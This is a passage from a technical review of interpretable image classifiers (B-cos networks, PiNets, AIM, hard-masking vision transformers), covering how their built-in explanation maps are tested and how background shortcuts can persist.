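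The design reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, raising $B$ from 1 to 2.5 lowered a B-cos network's accuracy from 93.5% to 92.4% and made its heatmaps better at locating evidence. The most accurate B-cos networks exceeded 80% on ImageNet. To test the heatmaps, Böhle and colleagues put photographs of different classes in a grid and measured the share of each class's positive heat that fell on the right photograph. This test needs no object masks, but it counts heat on the background of the right photograph as correct.

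### Adding up the map at the last step

Lobet and Chiaromonte's Pointwise-interpretable Networks, or PiNets, multiply each pixel's value by a coefficient and add up the products. An encoder extracts features from the picture, and a decoder turns them into the coefficients. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that a B-cos network's linear form appears only after all the layers have been collapsed into one. In a PiNet, a single sum connects the map directly to the score.

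Their own experiments show that this guarantees little about where the evidence is. They trained 30 networks of each type to detect triangles in synthetic pictures of grey shapes. With a poorly chosen decoder, the networks were accurate and their maps still accounted exactly for the final sum, but the maps looked random. The encoder had already recognised the triangle, and the decoder only passed the answer on through arbitrary pixels.

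A decoder that mirrors the encoder produced maps that mostly highlighted the triangles. With further training techniques, these maps were about as good as Grad-CAM's when each method used its best threshold. Adding masks for only 25 pictures to the 800 class labels made the maps nearly perfect after thresholding.

The coefficients on an object can still depend on its surroundings, as with the cat and the litter box. Lobet and Chiaromonte test for this partly by multiplying the picture by its map and running the network again. The prediction may change if it depended on something the map leaves out. Averaging ten PiNets gave the smallest drop in accuracy.

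They also trained a PiNet on satellite images, using only the total area of water and land in each image as labels. Its maps located water with an IoU of 0.256, compared with 0.332 for a network trained on full segmentations. They tested classification only on the synthetic shapes, where the networks were very accurate, so how much accuracy PiNets lose on ordinary photographs is unknown.

### Blocking parts of the picture

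*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) blocks parts of the feature maps instead of weighting pixels. At several layers, a small added network gives each cell a 0 or a 1, and the classifier receives only the cells with a 1. Alshami and colleagues describe the result as "what you see causes what you get". The added network learns which cells to keep from the training labels alone, although an optional extra loss can push it to keep only 25% or 35% of them.

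They tested AIM on the same kind of waterbird and landbird pictures as Rao and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% for an ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny to 78.1% with AIM, and in-mask share rose from 57.2% to 68.5%. Another version, which also used masks at a finer layer, reached 77.1% accuracy with no change in average in-mask share, so relying less on the background again did not require more heat on the bird. AIM did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, and it raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 89.2% to 90.7%.

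The in-mask shares come from Grad-CAM rather than from AIM's own masks, so they do not measure the part of the system that has a guarantee. The guarantee applies to mask cells rather than image pixels. In the version with the best worst-group accuracy, the masks have 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 cells. Each cell has a large receptive field, so a cell kept on the bird can carry information about the water around it. The same is true in the networks for which HiResCAM is exact.

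*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) closes this gap by blocking parts of the input itself. One network selects patches of the picture, and a second network predicts from those patches alone. The second network prevents blocked patches from exchanging information with the selected ones at any layer, so the blocked pixels cannot directly affect the prediction.

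The blocked patches can still influence the prediction through the selection. The first network receives the whole picture, so its choice of patches can encode information about the rest. For example, it could keep the left half of a boat when the picture contains water and the right half when it does not, and the second network could learn this code. Lobet and Chiaromonte cite earlier research in which networks did encode their predictions in the explanation. A tester can check for this by changing the rest of the picture, first with the selected patches kept fixed and then with the first network choosing again. If the prediction changes only after the new choice, the blocked area was influencing the selection.

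### What each kind of feedback takes for granted

| Feedback | What must be true | How a shortcut can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Changing pixels outside the mask | The mask leaves the shortcut outside, and the changes are large and varied enough to break its link with the label | It lies inside the mask, or noise leaves it recognisable |
| Corrections from people | The heatmap shows the shortcut in some picture that a person sees, and the person recognises it as a fault | The heatmap never highlights it |
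| A map inside the computation | The map accounts for the score or limits what reaches it, and the area outside the mask does not determine the map | The surroundings change the coefficients, the kept cells or the choice of patches |

Changing pixels relies least on the heatmap but most on the person who draws the mask, who has to know in advance what is irrelevant. It suits a hospital that already knows its scanners leave a tag in the corner. If nobody knows what the shortcut is, a heatmap can help identify candidates, and CAIPI's edited copies limit the damage when a candidate is wrong. A built-in map removes the doubt about how the final score was put together, but comparing it with a mask still gives little evidence of what the network relies on until someone changes the surroundings and runs the network again.
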